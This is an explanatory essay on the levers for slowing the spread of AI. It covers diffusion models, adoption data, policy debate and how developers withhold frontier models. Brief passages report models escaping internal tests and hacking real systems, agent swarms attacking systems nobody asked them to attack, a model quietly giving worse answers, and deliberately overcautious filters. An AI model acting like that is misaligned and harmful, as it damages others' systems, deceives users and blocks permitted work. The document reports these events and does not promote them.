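# Slowing the spread of AI on purpose: the available levers and who controls them

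## How AI spreads and where its spread can be slowed

The diffusion of a technology is its spread through a population of people and organisations, from first access to routine use. Sociologists and economists have studied the diffusion of seed corn, telephones and computers for most of a century. Artificial intelligence (AI) is unusual because a few companies, and the governments with authority over them, can grant or cut off access to the newest systems almost overnight. Slower decisions also affect diffusion. A legislature can forbid employers to use AI to screen job applicants, a school can ban chatbots from exams, and a utility can make a data centre wait years for power. Each of these is a lever, meaning a decision or rule that speeds or slows diffusion and that an identifiable actor can change. Most levers can be used in either direction. For example, a school that bans a chatbot one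 year may buy it for every pupil the next.

### Four stages from model to use

AI reaches people in four stages. A developer builds a model, today usually a large language model, which learns from huge amounts of text to write, program and operate other software. The developer then releases the model or withholds it. Firms turn it into products, such as a chatbot or a tool that drafts a doctor's notes. People and organisations adopt the products and, over time, reorganise their work around them.

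The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a similar division in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They separate invention (new methods), innovation (products that use the methods), adoption (one person's or firm's decision to use a product) and diffusion (the wider social process, including changes to firms, laws and norms). Narayanan's slides of the same title illustrate these stages in order with language models, an AI code editor, individuals who build simple apps for themselves, and extreme personalisation. The scheme has no separate stage for release, and one is needed now that leading developers finish models that the public cannot use.

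Limits on chips or electricity, or a moratorium (a temporary halt) on large training runs, restrict the development of new models. They mostly affect diffusion later, because models already on sale stay on sale, although chips and power also determine how many people those models can serve. Fewer parties control release than any other point. A developer can offer a model to everyone who pays, only to approved users, or to nobody outside the company, and can change that policy in a day. The exception is an open-weight model, whose trained parameters the developer has published. Anyone with suitable hardware can keep running a copy, and nobody can recall it.

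Safety law, licensing and liability have the most effect when firms try to turn a model into a product. Narayanan and Kapoor compiled about 50 applications in which institutions base decisions, such as bail or insurance, on software's predictions of a person's behaviour. Most used simple statistical methods that are decades old, and none used modern language models. Narayanan and Kapoor say safety is the main reason for this. For example, Epic, a maker of hospital software, sold a tool for predicting sepsis that looked accurate in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. The tool had learned partly from whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for the condition.

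Adoption and reorganisation depend on decisions by millions of people and organisations, including schools, unions, professional bodies, employers and customers. Taxes and subsidies change what each of them finds worthwhile. Each decision has little effect on its own, but a hospital whose nurses distrust a tool will not reorganise its wards around it, however good the underlying model is.

A policy can slow the diffusion of AI without slowing the development of new models, or the reverse. A ban on AI in hiring would not stop developers from training models, and a halt to training would still let firms spend the next ten years installing existing ones. Diffusion and development do affect each other, since customers' payments help to finance new models and developers learn things from real-world use that they can't learn in a laboratory. Narayanan and Kapoor compare AlphaZero, a program that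 mastered chess within hours by playing against itself, with self-driving cars, which took more than two decades because each round of learning required cautious trials on real roads. A rule against road trials would therefore slow development as well as use.

AI researchers expect a long gap between capability and use. In a large 2023 survey, the median respondent expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2047 but not to have automated all labour until 2116 (cited in Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, RAND, 2026). The dates are now outdated, and the wording of such questions can shift answers by ten to fifteen years, but wording alone is unlikely to explain a 69-year gap.

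### The S-curve and the Bass model

Adoption within a population tends to follow an S-shaped curve, a pattern popularized by the American sociologist Everett Rogers in *Diffusion of Innovations* (1962). A few adventurous people adopt early, the majority follows after watching them, and the curve flattens when only the reluctant remain. Rogers found that the speed of adoption depends partly on whether an innovation is clearly better than the old way, fits existing habits, is simple, is cheap to try, and can be seen in use by others. A free chatbot has nearly all of these traits, but few of them apply to an AI system that a hospital must connect to its patient records.

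In 1969 Frank Bass, an American marketing scholar, put the curve into one equation:

dF/dt = (p + qF)(1 − F)

F is the share of eventual adopters who have already adopted, so 1 − F is the share who have not yet adopted. The coefficient p represents outside influence, such as advertising, news or an order from the boss, which operates even before anyone has adopted. The coefficient q represents the influence of existing users, which strengthens as F grows. M is the eventual number of adopters, so the number who have adopted at any moment is M × F.

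Take p = 0.03 and q = 0.38 a year, values for illustration only and not estimates for AI. At launch the people who have not yet adopted do so at a rate of 3% a year. Once half have adopted, the rate among the rest is 0.03 + 0.19 = 0.22, about seven times as high. Solving the equation puts the halfway point at ln(2 + q/p) / (p + q) years, which is ln(14.67) / 0.41, or about 6.5. The same solution shows what happens when somebody interferes:

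| Years until adoption reaches | 10% of eventual adopters | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| No interference | 2.3 | 6.5 | 11.8 |
| Halve q | 2.7 | 9.6 | 19.1 |
| Halve p | 3.5 | 8.4 | 13.9 |
| Release one year later | 3.3 | 7.5 | 12.8 |
| Halve M | 2.3 | 6.5 | 11.8 |

Weakening the pull of existing users causes a delay that is slight at first but very large by the end. When outside influence is weakened, more than half of the resulting delay builds up before the first tenth of adopters has arrived. Releasing a year late shifts the whole adoption curve a year later but otherwise leaves it unchanged. Halving M, the ceiling on the number of users, halves the number of users at every date without changing how long adoption takes.

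The levers correspond only roughly to these quantities. Advertising limits plausibly lower p, while an employer's order to use AI, a public training campaign or an AI button added unasked to everyone's word processor raises it. Stigma lowers q, and so do rules that keep people from seeing colleagues or classmates benefit. A law that bars AI for a whole use or age group lowers M, as does a lack of broadband. Withholding a finished model from the general public delays the starting date. Price affects nearly all of these quantities, since fewer people will eventually buy an expensive product and fewer will try it on a whim.

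The equation is misleading for AI in several ways. It assumes a fixed product, but AI models change every few months, so M grows during adoption. It counts each adopter once, whether they ask a chatbot for a recipe or hand it half their job, and it leaves out people who stop using AI. New models also don't start again at the bottom of the adoption curve. *After the ChatGPT Moment* (2025), by the research group Epoch AI, found that almost all paid use of Anthropic's models through programming interfaces moved to the newest model within two months. Customers who have already built AI into their software only need to change a setting to switch. Delaying a model's release is therefore nearly the only way to slow their adoption of it, and this works only if no rival sells a model with roughly the same ability.

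### Whether AI obeys the usual speed limits

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI will take decades to transform the economy, however fast the models improve, because the main limits lie outside the technology. People change their habits slowly, and much of an organisation's knowledge is unwritten, so each organisation has to work out for itself what a new tool is good for. Their main precedent, taken from the economic historian Paul David, is the electrification of factories. For nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central generating station, electric dynamos had little measurable effect on productivity. Factory owners who electrified gained little until they rebuilt their factories around the production line and changed how they hired, trained and organised their workers.

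The essay's figures for AI show the same gap between having a technology and using it. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, the kind that produces text, images or code, but this use took up only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. A sequel, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), states that "Deployment is not diffusion". Its best example is ChatGPT, the chatbot that the American company OpenAI launched in late 2022. Almost a year after OpenAI added slower and more capable "thinking" models to it, fewer than 1% of users used one on any given day. Use of these models rose dramatically after OpenAI released GPT-5, which picks the model automatically. Product design is therefore also a lever on how fast AI spreads.

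Counts of users, however, suggest that AI is spreading unusually fast. Epoch AI compared ChatGPT with a century of household technologies. Electricity took around four decades to reach 70% of American households and the telephone around six, though the typical time fell over the century from about 40 years to about 17. If ChatGPT had followed that trend, it would have reached 10% of the population after about eight years and 30% after ten and a half. Epoch estimates that 10% of Americans were using it weekly in just under two years, and 30% about six months later. Even the Bass example above, in which existing users influence others fairly strongly, takes 4.7 years to reach 30% of eventual adopters. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* also finds that generative AI reached close to 53% of the population within three years, faster than the personal computer or the internet.

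Narayanan and Kapoor distrust comparisons between the spread of AI and that of the personal computer, because a personal computer was a large purchase and a chatbot costs nothing to try. They think ChatGPT's first 100 million users, who came within two months, were people trying it out of curiosity. The next 100 million took about a year. *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), a reply to them, criticizes the comparison from the opposite side, arguing that search engines, social media and smartphones resemble AI more closely and took years, not decades, to spread. Surveys of adults also miss the AI that runs inside companies' own software. The reply concedes that Narayanan and Kapoor may be right about how fast AI spreads, but it objects to calling AI "normal", because slow adoption by institutions is evidence about the institutions and only weak evidence about the technology.

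Much of this dispute disappears if we distinguish trying AI from depending on it. The remaining disagreement is over whether AI can lower the barriers to its own adoption. The trading firm Citadel Securities argues that it cannot, in a note quoted in the blog post *Recursive technology, non-recursive adoption, and Schumpeterian displacement* (2026), because systems that help to improve themselves do not thereby speed up the institutions that must adopt them. Narayanan and Kapoor agree, though they acknowledge in a footnote to their guide that they are more likely to be wrong if AI does come to improve itself. *Lab vs. Life*, an analysis of their essay, suggests two ways around the barriers. A flexible enough AI might adapt itself to the job, whereas employers had to rearrange jobs to suit earlier machines. Or bold firms and lightly regulated countries might outcompete the cautious, much as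 Uber grew while ignoring taxi laws.

Software is the best test so far, and the evidence there supports the critics. In April 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor judged that AI's effect on real software engineering appeared modest. About a year later, according to *AI is Not Normal Technology*, Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code had written about 90% of its own code. In *The state of AI in 2026*, the consultants Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui (2026) report that 31% of large organisations are extending coding agents (programs that carry out programming tasks on their own) across their business. Nearly a third of all respondents said their organisation had decided against buying some software because it could now build its own. These changes amount to reorganisation, and they took far less than 40 years. But programming is about the easiest case, because a computer can test the output at once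 and the users are programmers, advantages that hospitals and courts lack.

If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, friction already slows the spread of AI considerably, and deliberate measures would further slow a process that will take decades anyway. But if AI removes that friction, any slowing will have to come from laws, release decisions and refusals.

### How far AI has spread by late 2026

A significant part of humanity uses the largest chatbots. ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026, according to OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap*, up from about 500 million in April 2025 by Epoch AI's estimate. Alphabet reported in October 2026 that Google's Gemini app had passed 1 billion monthly users. In the United States, 62% of adults used generative AI by May 2026, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?*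 (2026). Nearly nine in ten of those users use it every week, but only a quarter use it every day, or about 15% of all adults.

Estimates of the share of American firms that use AI range from about a quarter to more than half, and surveys of large organisations give higher figures still. The low estimate comes from the US Census Bureau, which asks a representative sample of businesses every two weeks whether they used AI in any of their functions during the previous two weeks. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* shows this share rising from 17.3% in November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026. The higher estimate comes from Ramp, a company that handles corporate card payments, which found that 55.9% of its business customers paid for AI in September. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) likewise reports that "more than half of all businesses"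 paid for AI that month, but a sample of Ramp's customers can't support a claim about all businesses. In the survey by Tinkoff and colleagues, nearly nine in ten respondents reported regular AI use somewhere in their organisation, but more than a third of them work for organisations with revenue above a billion dollars.

These numbers are all correct, but they measure different things. A firm can use a free tool without paying, and it can pay for a subscription that its staff ignore, as the investor Benaich (2026) points out in *AI adoption in 2026*. The Census figures are best for most purposes because they cover firms of every size, but changes in the survey's wording make them hard to compare over time. The Bureau first asked about AI in "producing goods or services", and by that measure use rose from 3.7% of firms in September 2023 to about 10% in late 2025, according to *AI and Employment*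 (Tabarrok, 2026). The Bureau then widened the question to any business function, and the measured share jumped to about 18%. On 19 October 2026, following an executive order, it replaced "Artificial Intelligence" in the questionnaire with "Super Intelligence", as Willison (2026) reports in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*. Anyone using these figures to judge whether a new law or price has slowed adoption will have to allow for such changes.

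Larger firms are much more likely to use AI. Willison calculated from the same survey that 40.7% of firms with at least 250 employees used AI by early October, compared with 21.1% of those with five to nine. Adoption also varies by country. The newsletter writer Orrell (2026) reports in *The Daily Scrape* that a separate World Bank survey found AI in use at 42.7% of American firms and 23.4% of formal Indian ones, and that the bank named skills, electricity and broadband as the likely obstacles to catching up.

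Firms that have adopted AI often make limited use of it. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) analysed Census data from the winter of 2025–26 and found that 57% of adopters used AI in three business functions or fewer, most often sales and marketing. Only 2% had cut staff because of it. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Although 69% of their firms used AI, the executives themselves used it for an average of 1.5 hours a week, and nine in ten saw no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. An autumn revision, which Orrell summarises, raised the share of firms using AI to 78% and put AI's contribution to annual productivity growth at 0.2 percentage points.

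Employees often start using AI before their employers adopt it. About 41% of individuals reported using generative AI for work in November 2025 (Allen 2026, *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*), while about 18% of firms had adopted any AI by the end of the year. The gap is partly due to the surveys asking different people and the 18% counting small and large firms equally. Weighted by employment, the firms' share was 32%. But some employees are acting on their own. Bonney and colleagues found workers using AI at firms that had not adopted it. An employer that refuses to buy AI therefore prevents less AI use than its purchasing records suggest.

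On balance, only 4% of firms expect to go from using no AI to using some within three years, according to a Stanford Digital Economy Lab report on a survey of executives in seven countries between May and July 2026. Firms' improving record of forecasting their own adoption lends some weight to that figure. In 2023 American businesses expected the share of AI users to grow by more than a quarter in six months, and it grew by 14%, according to TechInformed's account of a paper from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis. By late 2025 their forecasts were close to accurate. Among firms of the kind that answer such surveys, few are left to start using AI, so levers that discourage first use, such as limits on advertising, can do little to slow its spread. Most further spread will come from these firms giving AI more of their work, which depends on the price of heavy use, the rules for particular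 tasks and the consent of the people who do those tasks now.

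## The case for slower diffusion and the case against it

People who want AI to spread more slowly argue that workers, regulators and security teams need time to prepare for it. Opponents reply that any delay keeps a useful technology from people who need it. A delay is therefore worthwhile only if people use the time to prevent more harm than the delay causes.

Suppose a product gives each user 10 units of benefit and 2 units of harm a year. If it is released a year late, each eventual user loses a net 8 units. If the developer spends that year halving the harm, each user gains 1 unit a year and needs eight years to make up the loss. If the harm is 8 units instead of 2, each user loses only 2 units from the delay, and halving the harm makes up for it in six months. If the developer would have fixed the fault within weeks of release anyway, the delay achieves almost nothing. Catastrophes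 are the main exception, because a fix after release comes too late.

### Time for workers and institutions to adjust

The argument from adjustment has three premises: AI changes the demand for work faster than people can retrain or legislatures can act, a sudden change does more damage than a gradual one, and workers and institutions would use extra time to adapt. If all three hold, slower diffusion reduces the damage.

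Few people dispute that AI moves faster than political institutions. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, compares these institutions to Treebeard, Tolkien's talking tree, who takes a whole day to say hello to another tree. In May 2025, Amodei predicted that AI could eliminate about half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years.

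If AI is already changing work too fast, the damage should appear first among young people, because AI can do many of the tasks that employers give to beginners. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, looked for this damage in monthly records from ADP, the largest provider of payroll software in the United States. They found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 16% relative to that of their peers in less exposed occupations, after allowing for changes that affected each firm as a whole. Employment of experienced workers held steady. The losses occurred mainly in occupations where AI replaces people's work rather than assisting with it.

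The three economists revised *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* in August 2026, using data up to June. By a simpler measure, the gap had grown from about 15% in July 2025 to 19%, mostly because employers hired fewer beginners rather than dismissing people. 冷眸 (2026) reports these details and the study's caveats in *年轻人的困境，不只是“更难找工作”*, an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu. The gap shrinks when the economists control for education, part of it predates the wide use of generative AI, and it is larger in ADP's data than in some national surveys. Once they also control for each firm's overall hiring, the result depends more on how they build the model.

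*The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) found no comparable damage in the US government's monthly household survey. Unemployment among recent graduates did not jump in the summer of 2026 compared with earlier summers, and it did not rise significantly relative to that of older graduates or young people without degrees. A broader rate that includes people who want a job but don't count as unemployed was nearly two percentage points higher, but it did not rise significantly either.

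Both findings can be true because they concern different outcomes. A graduate who fails to find a programming job and becomes a teacher widens the gap that Brynjolfsson and colleagues measure, but is not unemployed. Brynjolfsson sees "no sign of economy-wide job destruction", according to Slashdot's *Stanford Economist Now Believes an AI Job Apocalypse Is Unlikely* (2026). So far the evidence gives some support to protecting entry-level jobs in certain careers and very little to slowing AI across the whole economy.

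Slower adoption would not necessarily save entry-level jobs. 冷眸 argues that beginners acquire judgement by doing searches, first drafts and spreadsheets, and that employers notice AI can do these tasks but forget that people need the practice. Delay would keep such jobs open for longer but give employers no new reason to train people. The alternative is to help people adjust faster. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that in June 2026 Anthropic proposed wage insurance, capital accounts, tax incentives and a larger safety net. Wage insurance, which typically tops up the pay of people who lose a job and take a worse one, would do little for someone who never got a first job. Legislatures would also have to pass these measures, which would be slow.

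### Finding faults and preparing defences

Both sides accept that real use reveals faults that laboratory tests miss, as it did with the hospital software that failed to detect sepsis. Supporters of slower diffusion conclude that a small group should use a product first, so that the developer can fix faults before they harm many people. Opponents conclude that a small group will not find enough of the faults.

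A trial's chance of revealing a fault depends on how rare the fault is. If it appears once in 100,000 uses, a trial of 10,000 uses has only about a 10% chance of revealing it. A trial of 300,000 uses has a 95% chance, and a popular chatbot could reach that number in minutes. A short staged release therefore catches most faults of this kind with little delay. It works less well when the trial's users differ from later ones, for example because none of them speak Bengali or work in a hospital. It also can't reveal effects that need mass use or many years to appear, such as what happens to a profession that stops training beginners.

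The argument about defence is that defenders benefit from having a model before people who would misuse it. A model that finds weaknesses in software helps both attackers and defenders, but an attacker needs only one weakness, while defenders have to repair many across thousands of organisations. For example, while Anthropic delayed training its next model in autumn 2026, it found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Anthropic's own models found many of the issues.

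But Anthropic had both the model and the engineers. A water company without access to the model gains little from a delay, because it can't use the model to look for weaknesses in its own systems. The argument therefore supports giving defenders early access more than making everyone wait. Any head start ends once attackers can get a similar model elsewhere.

### Time to deliberate

Some decisions about AI will be hard to reverse, and the public should have a say in them. Public debate takes time, so a slower pace would allow better decisions. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) illustrate this by imagining the years 1925 to 2025 compressed into ten. In that decade, the Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations,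 later wrote that deciding within 24 hours would have been far riskier.

The thought experiment speeds up everything equally, but MacAskill and Moorhouse think reality would be worse because technology would accelerate while human thought and institutional timetables did not. It would be as if people lived through a century of inventions but were awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. They give a small example from the pandemic, when American regulators met to consider the Pfizer vaccine almost a month after the company announced its trial results, possibly because the rules required 15 days' public notice.

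MacAskill and Moorhouse want people to prepare for faster progress, but they do not conclude that AI should spread more slowly. They want some uses to spread faster. They argue that tools that improve collective decisions should be in wide use before progress accelerates, and that governments should remove the bureaucratic obstacles to their own use of advanced AI. This weakens the argument for a general slowdown. Voters and officials who have never used a system are badly placed to debate it, so good deliberation may require slowing a few uses that are hard to reverse while letting most others spread.

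### What a delay costs

The strongest objection to slowing diffusion is that if AI can cure a disease or raise a poor farmer's income, some people will die or stay poor because of the delay. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years.

If Amodei is right, delaying those cures by even a year would do terrible harm. But drug design requires capable models in perhaps a few thousand laboratories, so a developer could keep a model from the general public and still give it to medical researchers. The harm is harder to avoid where the benefit depends on wide use, as with medical advice for people who can't reach a doctor. The loss to the whole economy from a short delay looks small so far, since nine in ten executives in the four-country survey described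 earlier saw no effect of AI on productivity. A delay could still hurt the people who are already benefiting.

Another objection is that rivals won't wait. If AI gives its users an advantage, a firm or country that holds back gives that advantage to its competitors. The objection is most convincing for developers. In the newsletter post *AI: Dario's ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, Parekh (2026) relays Amodei's estimate that only a few months usually separate the leading American developers, and that their lead over China seldom exceeds six to twelve months. A six-week delay therefore matters to them. It matters less to most users of AI. The first factories to electrify gained little initially, and latecomers could copy what worked. Armies and software companies risk more by waiting, because their rivals can exploit a lead quickly.

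The last objection is that slower diffusion could concentrate power. If only a few organisations are allowed to use the most capable AI, and it gives them an economic or political advantage, they could become too strong for anyone to restrain. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore recommend that many parties, within and across countries, keep access to the most capable systems. Access for several hundred independent organisations, including competitors, universities and foreign governments, would address much of this concern even if the general public had to wait.

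### Fast development with slow diffusion

Both sides have reason to fear that developers will keep improving their models at full speed while release decisions and rules hold back everyone else's use. The gap between developers' models and the public's would then be roughly the pace of progress multiplied by the delay. If the public gets every model six months late and progress doubles in speed, the public falls twice as far behind even if the delay stays the same. Such a speedup is realistic. According to The Straits Times, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reported in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with the help of AI.

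Holding back releases defeats most of the purpose of slower diffusion, because people cannot adjust to a system they have never seen, and each release brings a larger jump. Opponents also argue that it concentrates power in a few companies. Holding back a release does not prevent accidents inside the developer, either. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) reports that during the summer of 2026, models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and other companies escaped internal tests and in some cases hacked into real systems. Preventing such accidents requires limits on training and on developers' own use of their models.

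### Amodei's two essays and Karpf's objection

The leading recent call for such limits is Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, which asks developers to improve their models' capabilities more slowly. He gives two reasons. The first is that AI has advanced much faster since about the summer because developers use it to build the next generation of AI. The second is that a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, including those of the company Hugging Face. Amodei fears that within six to twelve months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

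He proposes three steps:

- **Embedded evaluators.** Leading developers give outside evaluators the same continuous access as employees, so that they can check safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately.
- **Coordination among democracies.** Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, with government support where the law makes such agreements difficult.
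- **Global coordination.** Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, outlines legislation for companies whose AI models are the most capable or close to it. Developers would have to assess the risks whenever they begin to train such a model or use it internally, and let evaluators work inside the company. Government agencies or licensed testers could block a release or a training run. Developers would also have to wait before using a much more capable model to improve its successor. An agency would stop models that crossed set capability thresholds without matching safeguards. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*, explains that Amodei prefers these thresholds to a cap on computing power because the thresholds reward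 developers for making models safer.

Amodei rejects a halt, calling it "both infeasible and undesirable". He fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first, he does not want to lose the benefits, and he believes that developers can build AI safely. Puel (2026) points out in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l'IA (texte intégral)* that in January 2026 Amodei had thought even slowing down was fundamentally impossible. Amodei also defends his opposition to the pause that campaigners proposed in 2023. He argues that the models were then too weak to teach researchers much about controlling dangerous ones, but that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk.

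Most of this concerns development. The measures that affect diffusion are mainly the power to block releases and Anthropic's decision to pause the general release of new frontier models until it has better filters against misuse. Anthropic also postponed pretraining, the first stage of building its next model, by six weeks, from November to January at the earliest. CyberScoop mistakenly describes this as a delay to a release. Anthropic limited its employees' use of one frontier model as well. Pausing only releases would have widened the gap in access between its staff and everyone else.

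Dave Karpf, a scholar of political communication, argues in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that the industry should not police itself. He accepts that Amodei is sincere but objects that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic, which can revise them when they become inconvenient. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf answers that the government requires bank supervision and can impose heavy fines. He predicts that evaluators who earn a fifth of what the engineers at the next desk earn will eventually apply for the engineers' jobs. He expects the arrangement to be closer to that of Arthur Andersen, the auditor that failed to restrain the energy company Enron. Trent (2026), in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, likewise argues that slowing the frontier protects the companies already there.

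Karpf wrote before the November essay, which answers part of his objection by calling for an agency that could stop a training run. OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, published their own call for limits the same day but, as Parekh notes, did not say who would enforce them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports much of Amodei's legislation but objects that Anthropic's race to build superintelligence pushes its competitors to race too.

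Anthropic's conduct also lends some support to Karpf's doubts about voluntary restraint. Amodei wants the law to make developers wait 60 to 90 days before they use a new frontier model to improve the next one. Anthropic's voluntary wait is 14 days, although Amodei says the company may lengthen it.

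## Developers who keep their strongest models back

Developers can withhold a model from the public to different degrees. By November 2026 Anthropic was selling one version of a model to everybody and a less restricted version to vetted organisations, while its own researchers used a stronger model that nobody outside the company could buy. The table lists the main forms of withholding, from strictest to mildest.

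| Form | What outsiders still get | Who in the company usually decides |
|---|---|---|
| Internal use only | Whatever results the developer publishes | The chief executive, on advice from safety staff |
| Named partners | The model, if the developer invites them | Executives and security staff |
| Vetted users | The model, if they apply and pass the checks | Staff who review applications |
| Public release with some abilities blocked | The model for most tasks, and a refusal or a weaker model for the rest | The teams that build and tune the filters |
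| Regional exclusion | Everything in some countries, nothing in others | Executives and lawyers |
| High price | Everything, if they can afford it | Product and finance managers |

Companies disclose little about who made a particular decision, so the last column is only a guide. At OpenAI, staff on the Safety Advisory Group review test results and recommend a decision to the company's leaders, who make the final choice. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has left the final decision to the chief executive and a designated officer. Google's policy mentions corporate governance bodies without naming anyone, and none of the three companies' policies gives outsiders a vote.

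Developers usually exclude regions more for legal or geopolitical reasons than because of a model's abilities. Google released its Bard chatbot in the United States and the United Kingdom in March 2023 but not in the European Union until July, after Ireland's data-protection regulator had asked for more information. Anthropic does not sell its models in China, and in September 2025 it extended the ban to companies elsewhere that Chinese firms control.

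### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and had no plans to make it generally available. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model could surpass all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software weaknesses. It found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and another in a line of video-processing code that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the problem.

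Anthropic instead offered the model to selected organisations through a programme called Project Glasswing. The twelve launch partners included Anthropic itself, Apple, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. They also included Google, Microsoft and Amazon, which build competing models. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access. They could use the model to look for weaknesses in their own systems and in open-source code, and Anthropic set aside up to $100 million in free usage for them.

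A 22 May update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity weaknesses. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, found 400 of them. Mozilla found and fixed 271 weaknesses in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Anthropic's best public model at the time. One bank used Mythos Preview to stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer.

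Repairs lagged far behind discovery. Anthropic used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, and by the model's own estimate it found 6,202 serious weaknesses. Reviewers, most of them from independent security firms, checked 1,752 of these and judged 62% to be real and serious. If that rate holds for the rest, the model found nearly 3,900 real and serious weaknesses. Maintainers had patched 75, or about 2% of that number. A serious bug took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to report bugs more slowly. The count was early and probably incomplete, but Anthropic concluded that the limit on software security had shifted from finding weaknesses to checking, reporting and fixing them.

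On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, bringing the total to about 200. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says many of the newcomers worked in power, water, healthcare and communications, and that a major attack on most of them could affect more than 100 million people. The public would have to wait for filters strong enough to prevent misuse, and as far as Anthropic knew, no developer had yet built them.

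One week later, and nine weeks after the original announcement, Anthropic judged its filters robust enough and released Claude Fable 5 to the public. Fable 5 is the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which replaced Mythos Preview for the Glasswing partners, but separate AI systems screen requests to Fable 5. If a request concerns hacking, biology or chemistry, or looks like an attempt to copy the model's abilities into a rival model, the older and weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. Mythos 5 users can use that model for hacking requests. Later that month, a US government order interrupted access to both models.

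Anthropic did publish test results for the filters, though the change within a week looks abrupt. Outside testers competing for rewards spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, a technique that reliably defeats the filters, but the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief first test. Anthropic said it aimed to make such techniques slow and costly enough for it to catch people using them, since it thought preventing them completely was probably impossible.

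To release Fable 5 quickly, Anthropic also accepted filters that block many harmless requests. A company manager told Axios (*Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*, 2026) that the company was being "deliberately more conservative" and that some legitimate scientific and security work would go to the weaker model. The filters intervened in fewer than 5% of sessions, but they affect some users far more than others. A biologist would lose the stronger model for most of her work, while a novelist might never notice the filters.

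Under one restriction, Fable 5 at first gave worse answers to some questions about machine-learning research without telling the user, which the policy analyst Dean W. Ball called "shockingly hostile", according to *Behold Mythos!*, an article on the education site DeepLearning.AI. Anthropic quickly changed the model to refuse such requests or pass them to the weaker model, and to tell the user in both cases.

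Access has widened since then, and prices have fallen. In October Anthropic replaced Glasswing's partner list with a programme that security teams can apply to, with three levels of access. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, vetted security teams and life scientists can now use Mythos 5.2, while the public gets the same model with filters under the name Fable 5.2. The public now loses little for most purposes. On a test of scientific research tasks, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 75.3%.

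AI companies charge by the token, a fragment of text averaging about three quarters of a word. A scan that reads 10 million tokens of code and writes 1 million would have cost $375 with Mythos Preview once the free usage ran out. The same scan cost $150 with Mythos 5 and costs $120 with Mythos 5.2.

### Giving defenders a head start

Google and OpenAI have also adopted the idea that defenders should get dangerous abilities first. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes the present as a "defender's window", a period when AI can give defenders an advantage that may not last. It proposes that governments help defenders get advanced AI and require developers, hosting companies and users to secure the systems they control.

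In July 2026, Google reserved a cybersecurity model, Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber, for governments and trusted partners. TechRepublic's *Google Holds Back Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber as CodeMender Enters Preview* (2026) notes that Google did not publish its criteria for choosing them. In September, Google launched the Fairwind Program, which has more than 650 partners, according to Flynn's *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* (2026). Priority goes to governments, operators of critical infrastructure and makers of widely used software. Partners must limit use of the models to their security staff and protect accounts with measures such as multi-factor authentication. These conditions matter because each new partner adds people who could leak access or lose a password.

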